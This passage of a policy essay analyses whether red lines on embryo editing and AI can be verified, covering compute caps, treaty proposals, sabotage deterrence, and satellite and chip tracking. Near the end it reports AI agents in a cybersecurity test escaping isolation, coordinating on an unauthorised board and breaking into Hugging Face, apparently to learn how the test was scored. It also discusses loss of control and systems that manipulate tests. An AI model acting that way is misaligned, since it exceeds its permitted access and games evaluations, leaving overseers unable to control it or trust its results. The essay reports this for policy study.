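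A clinic still could not fully check an edited embryo before transferring it. It can test a few cells, but testing them all would destroy the embryo, as the South African meeting heard, and the untested cells might not carry the same edits. Most couples have a safer alternative. If both parents carry a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a three in four chance of being free of it, and a clinic can test several and transfer a healthy one. Every embryo would inherit the disease only in very rare cases. The medical demand for editing is therefore small, although demand for taller or cleverer children might be much larger if editing could ever produce them.

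Scientists' opinions seem to be moving too. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego who was not involved in the Columbia work, said that "the cat's out of the bag". In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist reports hearing from scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but are afraid to say so. If there are many such scientists, the stigma is more fragile than public statements suggest, because each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

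### What happens when investors pay

Private money weakens most of the checks. The funder wants the result, so it will not withdraw a grant to stop the work. A company can sell to parents without publishing a paper. It can also choose and pay its ethics board, which gives even honest members a reason to approve the work.

The researchers best able to notice a breach may come to depend on the same investors. Paula Amato, who works on embryo editing in Oregon, told NPR that money from "technology bros" would be welcome because the government provides so little. Egli has discussed the subject with Armstrong, and his 2026 study included collaborators from industry, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. None of this is improper, and public support for careful research might produce better evidence on safety. But a scientist whose laboratory relies on an investor has more to lose by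 reporting that investor's company.

Some checks would remain. Companies that announce their plans are easier to watch than He Jiankui was, and those that hope for FDA approval have a reason to avoid scandal, though this reason is much weaker for companies that plan to operate abroad. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, have called for standards backed by credible international oversight. They are in effect asking governments to do what professional disapproval has so far done on its own.

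### When a profession can police a ban

A ban is easier to keep without inspection if few people have the skills to break it. This is still mostly true of cloning, because very few teams have cloned a primate, but it is becoming less true of embryo editing. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley who strongly opposes edited babies, told KQED that researchers already know how to fix a mutation in an embryo. Fertility clinics all over the world can carry out the remaining steps.

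Those few people must also depend on the same gatekeepers. If one journal, funder or regulator refuses and another accepts, the refusal does little more than delay the scientist. Anyone who works in Britain needs permission from its licensing authority, but a clinic in Honduras doesn't.

Scientists can act only on breaches they can see. Hwang published photographs that anyone could compare, but Clonaid never allowed the DNA test needed to check its claim. Outsiders could see He Jiankui's experiment only once he entered it in a registry, after the twins had been born. The profession would do better if clinics had to register every embryo transfer beforehand and somebody had the job of checking the registry.

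The last condition is that scientists' careers depend on the approval of colleagues who object to a breach. Porteus and Mello did object, but only in private, and He Jiankui could expect to gain more honour from a successful birth than he would lose through their disapproval. That expectation was badly wrong. The next person to try will know what happened to him, but may have investors and customers and not need a university post.

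## Must AI limits be inspected? The opposing views and the incentive to defect

AI companies already have rich investors, paying customers and staff who can build a career without publishing in journals, all of which embryo-editing start-ups are looking for. Colleagues' disapproval is unlikely to keep them from doing anything profitable. Some researchers conclude that serious limits on AI will need inspectors. Others think that rival states can restrain each other without inspectors, or that a promise without inspection would be better than nothing. They disagree largely because they differ on what a party could gain by breaking the limit.

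An AI red line is a proposed absolute prohibition on a use of AI, a behaviour of AI systems or a kind of AI development. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes uses from behaviours. People choose how to use AI, so a law can punish them for prohibited uses. A prohibited behaviour is something an AI system must not do, such as spying on somebody through a webcam, even to fulfil a legitimate request. A government can keep a promise about use by never ordering that use, but it can keep a promise about behaviour only if developers know how to make their systems comply.

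### The case for inspectors

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

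The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its main limit would apply to training compute, the amount of calculation used to create a model, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and the coalition would monitor the work.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.

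DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much as the ceiling allows. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Better algorithms can also make models more capable, so the treaty would restrict some research. Officials would check compliance with those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers.

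Scher and colleagues ask for so much because the parties would not trust each other and a lead in AI can disappear quickly. A country that stopped while its rival secretly carried on could fall behind before it noticed. The group estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap may have narrowed since then. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

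They admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with the support of 12 Nobel laureates, is less specific. It urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A year after the launch, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Governments will almost certainly miss the 2026 deadline.

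Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed enforcing red lines through trade in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether its regulations met a common standard. A company that sells its models abroad would have a lot to lose. But the proposal would do little to restrain a secret military project, which has no customers, although the rest of the country's economy might suffer if others found out.

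### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states can deter each other without a treaty. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival would have good reason to wreck the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. The rival could secretly spoil the training, hack the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it.

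This is an unusually direct answer to Iklé's question about what should follow detection. Sabotage requires no signed agreement or inspectors, and it cancels the gain G in the earlier inequality if the rival detects the project in time.

The threat also has to be believable, which is harder to achieve. A training run that could produce a dominant system may look much like one for the next commercial product. A state would have to choose between attacking early, which risks a war over a commercial product, and waiting for proof, which may leave it too late to act. Governments have often held back despite seeing suspicious activity, as the United States did over the Soviet orbital missile tests in 1967.

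Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect preventive conflict, at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other. If Burdette and colleagues are right, peace is more likely to hold, but the threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent, because leaders who do not expect an attack will not stop for fear of one.

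The proposals of Hendrycks and of Scher overlap more than they seem to. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows the coalition to disrupt a superintelligence project if other pressure fails. They would use inspectors so that disruption had to be considered less often.

### Promises without inspectors

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues for an agreement that would need no enforcement machinery. He accepts that the advantage from breaking an AI treaty could be "tremendous", but points out that the future superintelligence would have some influence over what happened next. If people around the world had publicly agreed that nobody should profit from treachery over AI, a superintelligence that broadly shared human values would understand this, perhaps because the agreement was in its training data. It could then refuse to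 reward the people who had cheated to create it, and might even punish them. Anyone who foresaw this would expect to gain nothing by cheating.

The obvious objection is that a cheat might build a system that obeys its owner and ignores promises made to rivals. Manheim replies that such a system would be untrustworthy, and that building it would be disastrous for its creators too. He may be right, but a government that had decided to cheat would probably think it wanted an obedient system. It could also persuade itself that it was cheating for a good cause and that a fair-minded machine would agree. Manheim says only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally". That seems about right, and the agreement may still be worth having, since it would require almost nothing.

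Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also wants a pact between governments that do not trust each other, but with some verification. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who previously worked on international money-laundering rules, thinks the two governments could agree on which catastrophes to avoid even while they disagree about privacy, censorship and military use. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. When the signs appeared, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance rational.

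Wagman's plan could also work with weaker monitoring than the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, at least at first. Parties give up less by pausing one kind of research for a few months than by forgoing superintelligence for decades, so they gain less by cheating. But by the time the warning signs appear, the technology is more valuable, and each side has more reason to suspect that the other will continue the research.

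Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends postponing red lines until gradual confidence-building has created a minimum of trust. The two governments would begin with narrow technical problems and share tools for dealing with them. This order is sensible for talks that have plenty of time, but it suits a limit on fast-moving technology less well because the incentive to defect may grow faster than the trust.

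### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The United States and China have already made some promises about AI without providing for inspectors. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty, and such a statement does not legally bind their successors.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add new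 guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The newest commitment is broader than the nuclear one but less certain. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

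Bessent described two different rules, one about every military decision and one about major operations. Only the first would clearly cover a drone that picks its own target. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. In September the two governments had made the same announcement in nearly the same words, so the difference in November is a reason for caution. China may have agreed to something and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a shared sentiment sound like a commitment. Neither report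 mentions nuclear weapons or the 2024 statement, so it is unclear whether the Trump administration stands by what Biden said.

### Who would gain from crossing each line

Neither government gives up much by making these promises, because neither wants a computer to start a war by itself. Keeping other red lines would mean giving up more. The table compares four of them. The gains it lists are rough estimates, since nobody has measured them.

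| Red line | Who would gain by crossing it | How much | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | A nuclear-armed state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack | Little, and perhaps less than nothing | A few nuclear weapons in orbit in the 1960s |
| Undisclosed impersonation of people | Fraudsters, some businesses, political operators and intelligence agencies | Little each time, but they can repeat it endlessly | Human cloning, where national laws differ and private parties may break them |
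| Uncontrolled self-replication | Hardly anyone, apart from some attackers; careless developers save money on safeguards | Little | Artificial earthquakes, if deliberate; the Sverdlovsk leak, if accidental |
| Training beyond a set limit | The leading companies and the states behind them | A lot, and possibly a decisive advantage | Soviet germ weapons |

#### Nuclear launch

A government that expected a surprise attack might be tempted by a machine that could order a launch within seconds, even if the attack had killed everyone with the authority to give the order. But a state can get most of the same protection from missile submarines, which would survive the attack, or by giving officers authority to launch if the capital is destroyed. A machine that launched on a false alarm could also get its own state destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because it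 feared a surprise attack, and by most accounts the system still left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

So states would probably observe this red line without a treaty, much as they had little reason to keep a single bomb in orbit. That would make it hard to attribute their compliance to the promise. A breach would be almost as hard to detect, because command software is among the things governments guard most closely.

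Governments are more tempted by uses that the rule only just allows. An AI system could analyse radar signals and recommend a launch to a president who has five minutes to decide. A human would still make the decision, but he might have no real way to question the recommendation. Several governments could want such a system because it would help them make sense of a confusing attack. As with ENMOD, the most useful applications may be the ones the rule leaves legal.

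#### Impersonation

The World Economic Forum group proposes requiring AI systems to always disclose that they are not human. Breaking this rule would help criminals who call pensioners and imitate their grandchildren's voices, and businesses whose customers hang up on machines. An intelligence agency could use thousands of AI systems posing as citizens to influence a foreign election.

No single breach would give one country power over another, so governments have little reason to threaten each other over one. But people may still break a rule when the gain is small. A fraudster might have G = 2 and L = 5, the same figures as for the less valuable weapon earlier. If he feels no shame and the police catch him once in a thousand times, he can expect to gain about 1.99 by breaking the rule, whereas the weapon's owner could expect a loss.

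Like the cloning declaration, this red line therefore relies on national law. But cloning needs skills that few people have, while anyone with a computer can run a chatbot under a false name. Governments could expect constant breaches and still find the rule useful, because it would bind large companies with reputations to protect.

#### Self-replication

An AI system that copies itself from computer to computer with nobody in control is of almost no use to its owner, because companies already run as many copies of a model as they like on their own machines. A state might want a cyber weapon that spreads without further orders, but a weapon that keeps spreading can reach the state's own networks, just as a plague can infect the army that released it.

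Developers are tempted to cut precautions because testing less and giving their systems more freedom saves time and money, and they may not notice the risk until a system escapes. An agreement between states not to release self-replicating AI would be easy to keep in the sense that nobody would order a breach, but it would be much less reliable as protection against accidents.

A limit can also cover more than it needs to because of its wording. The World Economic Forum group's rule says that AI systems must not autonomously copy themselves. Taken literally, this could cover an agent that starts several copies of itself to finish a job faster, even if its owner is watching and can stop them all. The group wants red lines to be clear and measurable, but it acknowledges that some on its list, such as advising on weapons of mass destruction, are hard to define.

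#### Training beyond the limit

A company that trained a much larger model than its competitors could sell a better product. A state might gain new weapons, stronger cyberattacks and faster research, including research into the next model. The forbidden model would also be useful every day in peacetime, unlike a bomb in orbit.

The cost of cheating depends on the size of the run. Suppose that an H100 chip manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities would then need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations:

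10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

A cheat could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, by using 16,000 chips for about ten weeks. The chips alone would cost around $500 million at 2025 prices. That is far too much for a university laboratory, but a large company or a rich state could afford it, and it is small compared with the advantage that some people expect.

The limit would also become less effective over time. If better algorithms tripled what a given amount of compute could achieve each year, a legal training run two years from now would match one nine times as large today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research as Scher and colleagues propose. In either case, the reward for a small breach would keep growing, and compliance in the early years would be weak evidence of compliance later.

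Soviet germ weapons are the closest parallel to AI because ambitious insiders promoted the forbidden work there too. AI has similar supporters in every leading company, and unlike the Soviet biologists, they also have a large lawful business that uses the same equipment.

### A prize, or a race nobody wins

People disagree most about how much a state could gain from superintelligence. Some expect a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A country might use AI to design new weapons, cripple its rivals' networks and manipulate their politics. A small lead might grow because the better AI would help build its successor.

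Others doubt that any country could get so far ahead. Patell and Guest cite several studies arguing that a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. To escape that threat, the leading state would have to find and disable nearly all the rival's weapons, or stop nearly all the missiles it launched. If it missed a few, it could lose several cities. If that is right, superintelligence would be very valuable but would not let one state dictate terms to another nuclear power.

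A separate argument is that no country would gain from building superintelligence, because whoever builds it will lose control of it. Scher and colleagues think this is the likely result of present methods. Wagman says that neither Washington nor Beijing would benefit from losing control, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that it would harm Americans, Chinese and everyone else. If every government accepted this argument, a ban on superintelligence would need no more inspection than a ban on artificial earthquakes, because nobody would want to break it.

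But it restrains only those who believe it. Let q be the chance that the builder keeps control, W the value of superintelligence if it does, and D the damage to the builder if it does not. Building it is worth

qW − (1 − q)D

If W = 50 and D = 100, a government that puts q at 0.5 expects to lose 25 by building, so it would have no reason to build. One that puts q at 0.9 expects to gain 35. The two governments face the same facts and may care equally about the damage, yet only the second would break a ban. At q = 0.9, a government would hold back only if it thought losing control was more than nine times as bad as success was good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously might well think so, but a leader who believes an enemy's victory would mean the end of his country might not.

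Even a government that believes in the danger may build if it expects its rival to do so anyway. Let V be what it would lose if the rival succeeded first, and assume that the risk of losing control is the same whoever does the building. The choice is then between

- building first, worth qW − (1 − q)D;
- standing aside while the rival builds, worth −qV − (1 − q)D.

The danger of losing control appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Building first is better by q(W + V), which is positive for any q above zero. This simplification leaves out two reasons to hold back: a race probably makes everyone more careless, and staying out might slow the rival down. But a government that thinks its own engineers are more careful has an extra reason to go first.

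The people who build AI already behave much like this. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Both companies have kept building more powerful models. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him.

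Inspectors could therefore be useful even between governments that both fear losing control. Fear of the technology alone does not stop a race, so each would still need evidence that the other was holding back, and a public warning is poor evidence. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Xi may be sincerely worried, but the country that is behind also has more to gain from a mutual slowdown. Wagman raises the same suspicion about American companies that call for a slower race while leading it.

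### Would a promise of restraint lower the stakes?

The calculation also suggests another way to weaken the incentive to defect: make losing the race less frightening. V would be smaller if a state expected to survive a rival's success. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might achieve this by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They are mainly concerned with preventing war. A government that expects an American superintelligence to destroy it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear escalation, and even if the superintelligence would never have been powerful enough to destroy it.

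They see two reasons why such a promise would be hard to believe. First, the balance of power would shift. Breaking the promise today would hurt a country that needs its allies and trading partners, but that country may lose almost nothing by breaking it once it no longer needs anyone. Second, people change. A president who means the promise may be out of office when it matters, and even one who is still in office may become more aggressive when total dominance is within reach.

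Countries usually make a promise credible by making it in public, so that breaking it damages their reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to a foreign adversary and won. Other governments punish a country with a bad reputation by refusing later deals, but this matters less to a country that can dictate terms.

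They therefore consider stronger measures, including some that would make it difficult or impossible to use AI to attack a rival's survival. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI system behaves. Even this promise of restraint would require verification, because rivals would have to be able to check that the rules were there and that the military had no other system without them.

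Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the real world than about the worst case, because foreign governments don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. A modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep them from starting a war. This is plausible, although the KGB's response to President Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons shows that a rival's officials may deny restraint even when it is genuine.

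### Breaches that nobody chose

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that somebody decides to break a ban. In the older cases, somebody generally did. A pilot had to drop the silver iodide, and He Jiankui had to transfer the embryos. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was an accident, but it happened in a laboratory whose work the Soviet government had ordered. An AI system, however, can do something forbidden against its owner's wishes.

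In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The World Economic Forum group lists breaking into computer systems among the things that AI must never do. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and the company had nothing to gain from it. According to Aguirre, a UN-backed scientific panel said in September that current safeguards were "unravelling".

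Threats cannot deter a break-in that nobody chose, but they can make owners take more care to prevent one. Suppose a developer thinks that its agents have a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious break-in over a year, and that better isolation would cut this to 1 per cent. If a break-in would cost the company 50 units in penalties and lost business, better isolation is worth 0.04 × 50 = 2 units a year to the company. If half of all break-ins are never discovered, it is worth only 1 unit. Developers will therefore spend too little on prevention if penalties are low or if they expect to hide accidents.

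Heavier penalties may lead an honest developer to hide an accident it has just discovered, when its rivals and the authorities most need to know, a drawback that does not arise with deliberate breaches. The World Economic Forum group recommends acting earlier in high-stakes cases, for instance by requiring developers to show that a system is safe before release and to build in an automatic shutdown. These requirements do not depend on anyone's motives, but they do need tests that a capable system cannot manipulate and somebody to check compliance.

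A state that cheats deliberately can also claim it was an accident. If Chinese AI agents disabled an American power grid, Beijing could say that a test had gone wrong, and American investigators might struggle to prove otherwise, as accusers have with lasers at sea. Governments could agree to hold each state responsible for whatever its AI systems do, intended or not. That would remove the excuse, but a state might then punish its rival for an accident. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help a little, because a government that reports an accident promptly is easier to believe than one that waits for an accusation.

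American companies have accepted some outside checks on their precautions. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have common standards to apply.

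If the auditors get good access, they could reduce the risk of another accident like the one at Hugging Face. They would do much less to reassure a foreign government, because the companies hire the auditors, the commitments are voluntary, and an audit of a company need not cover what the American military does with its own systems. Wagman similarly argued that Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies deals with the problem inside a laboratory but leaves Beijing unable to tell whether an American laboratory has carried on in secret.

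## Would a breach of an AI limit come to light?

Without inspectors, a government can learn of a broken promise by watching from outside, as the United States watched Soviet rocket tests, or from somebody involved, as when Vladimir Pasechnik talked about Soviet germ weapons. Both methods could reveal a breach of a limit on AI training, because training a leading model takes a huge industrial plant and hundreds of skilled people, but both will probably become less effective. They work much less well for limits on how people use AI.

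### What a large training run looks like from outside

Developers train a leading model by running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

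The research group Epoch AI looks for this machinery in commercial satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Pictures taken months apart also show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. In an August 2026 image of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, coloured smears over some of the fans helped Epoch AI conclude that one building was operating.

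Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. For a Google site in Omaha, they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But they once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

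Epoch AI's public database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. It lists 99 sites, the largest of which is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a company, SemiAnalysis, that does similar work and sells its own satellite-based model to businesses.

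This is impressive for a group without spy satellites, but hardly anyone was hiding from it. Epoch AI finds many of the sites it tracks through company announcements, news stories and local permits, and most of them are in the United States, where such documents are often public. A government that meant to break an agreement would publish much less. But its rivals' intelligence agencies have better cameras than Epoch AI, and can also intercept messages and recruit informants.

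### Following the chips

Chips leave records too, and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would set a rough but very high upper limit on the size of any cluster built in secret.

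Supply figures can also show what a rival cannot do. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Even without photographs, an American official who feared a vast secret Chinese cluster could take some comfort from that.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, while more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several distant sites, each less conspicuous than a single large one. But following every chip from the factory requires much more than watching from outside, because chipmakers and their host governments have to cooperate.

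The same is true of most proposals for checking AI agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers", each of which they think could eventually verify an agreement by itself:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that tap the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
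- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

They regard satellite images only as a supplement. The monitored state would have to admit the devices and allow the interviews, and whistleblower programmes work much better when it helps. Under an unverified ban, governments would therefore have to rely on their own intelligence, their satellites and whatever people chose to tell them. The three technical layers also need much more research before they could withstand a determined state, so even an agreement with inspectors would at first depend heavily on people.

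### What a building does not show

TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. The company reportedly meant to use them to answer users' requests and had no current plans to train models on them. If it later did train models there, the building would look the same from above. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is using a site, because AI developers rent computers from others under secret contracts.

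Measurements inside a data centre would reveal more. Training a model loads the chips differently from answering requests, so a power meter may help to distinguish the two, though Baker and colleagues consider such readings too coarse to settle whether a run broke a detailed rule. A meter also could not show whether the finished model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with one under the INF Treaty, where inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for an AI model, and experts do not agree on what it would measure.

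Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Satellites can therefore help detect a breach of a limit on training, but they are nearly useless for detecting forbidden uses of an existing model.

Small training sites are hard to find too. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. They rely on a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better than the program in the study, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state were actively hiding a site, nobody could rule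 out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on where governments set the limit. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as assumed earlier, 160 chips could exceed that limit in ten weeks while drawing about 0.2 megawatts. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine set the limit at 10²⁷. Exceeding that in the same time would take 160,000 chips and about 208 megawatts, which observers could hardly miss. The higher limit is much easier to police from outside, but it allows developers to train far more powerful models.

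### How falling compute needs weaken a limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide because the estimates measure progress differently. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, as Scher and Thiergart note. Each year's chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's.

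Suppose that governments want to prevent a particular dangerous model, which today would take 100,000 H100 chips and 130 megawatts to train. If the compute it needs falls threefold each year, and a cheat can obtain the latest chips, the power needed after t years is

130 / (3 × 1.6)^t megawatts

| Years from now | H100 chips, or their equivalent | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130 MW |
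| 1 | 33,000 | 27 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1.2 MW |

The site would drop below 10 megawatts after about 20 months. With a tenfold fall each year it would take 11 months, and with a sixtyfold fall less than seven. A cheat who had only today's chips would need about 28 months at the slowest of these rates. A treaty takes years to negotiate, so a limit that could be enforced using satellites when the talks began might no longer be enforceable that way by the time it came into force.

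The sum exaggerates the problem in one respect, because better methods help everyone and whoever has the most chips can usually still train the best model. If governments mainly fear that a rival will get far ahead of them, they need to watch only the largest clusters, which will remain visible. If they fear a model that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, they have to look for smaller and smaller sites, or restrict the research that makes it possible to train such a model at a small site. Barnett thinks that any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Governments would have to rely on interviews and informants to enforce them, because research can't be photographed.

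### Why a late discovery may be useless

Learning of a breach afterwards would probably be soon enough with blinding lasers, since others could still demand that the army destroy the weapons. But an AI model is a file, and even the largest models that anyone can download take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training normally produces many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so even a government that erased every copy could not prove it had done so.

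Late detection hardly matters when the gain from cheating is small, but whoever broke an AI limit would still have the model, whatever the punishment. Monitoring that catches a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the result "provides information, not a warning", as Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*.

How long a rival has to respond to a breach depends on what the cheat still has to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years. A rival that spotted the construction would have months to object, threaten or begin building its own. If the chips are already in place for lawful work, the rival might have only the ten weeks of the training run. By comparison, news of the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk took six months to become public.

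Discovering a breach late would still have some value. A few chips can run a model for one user, but a government that wanted the model to do the work of a large number of engineers would need many more, and other governments could try to cut off the supply. They could also resume their own training, and might catch up if the forbidden model was only a few months ahead. Their position would be much worse if the model could speed up research on its successor, because the lead might then grow while they debated what to do.

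### Does better monitoring favour watching from outside?

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that if governments try to solve these problems with better instruments, an agreement may become harder to reach. He begins with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

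His argument builds on the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described, and adds a feedback loop:

1. To check a training limit, a monitor collects data about chips, networks and workloads. From the same data, a good analyst could learn how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its computers are and how quickly the country could mobilise them in a crisis.
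2. Better AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival can store today's data and analyse it with tomorrow's models. A government that expects this will hand over less.
3. With less data, more doubt remains about compliance. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement can point to the doubt and demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which revives the original fear of spying.

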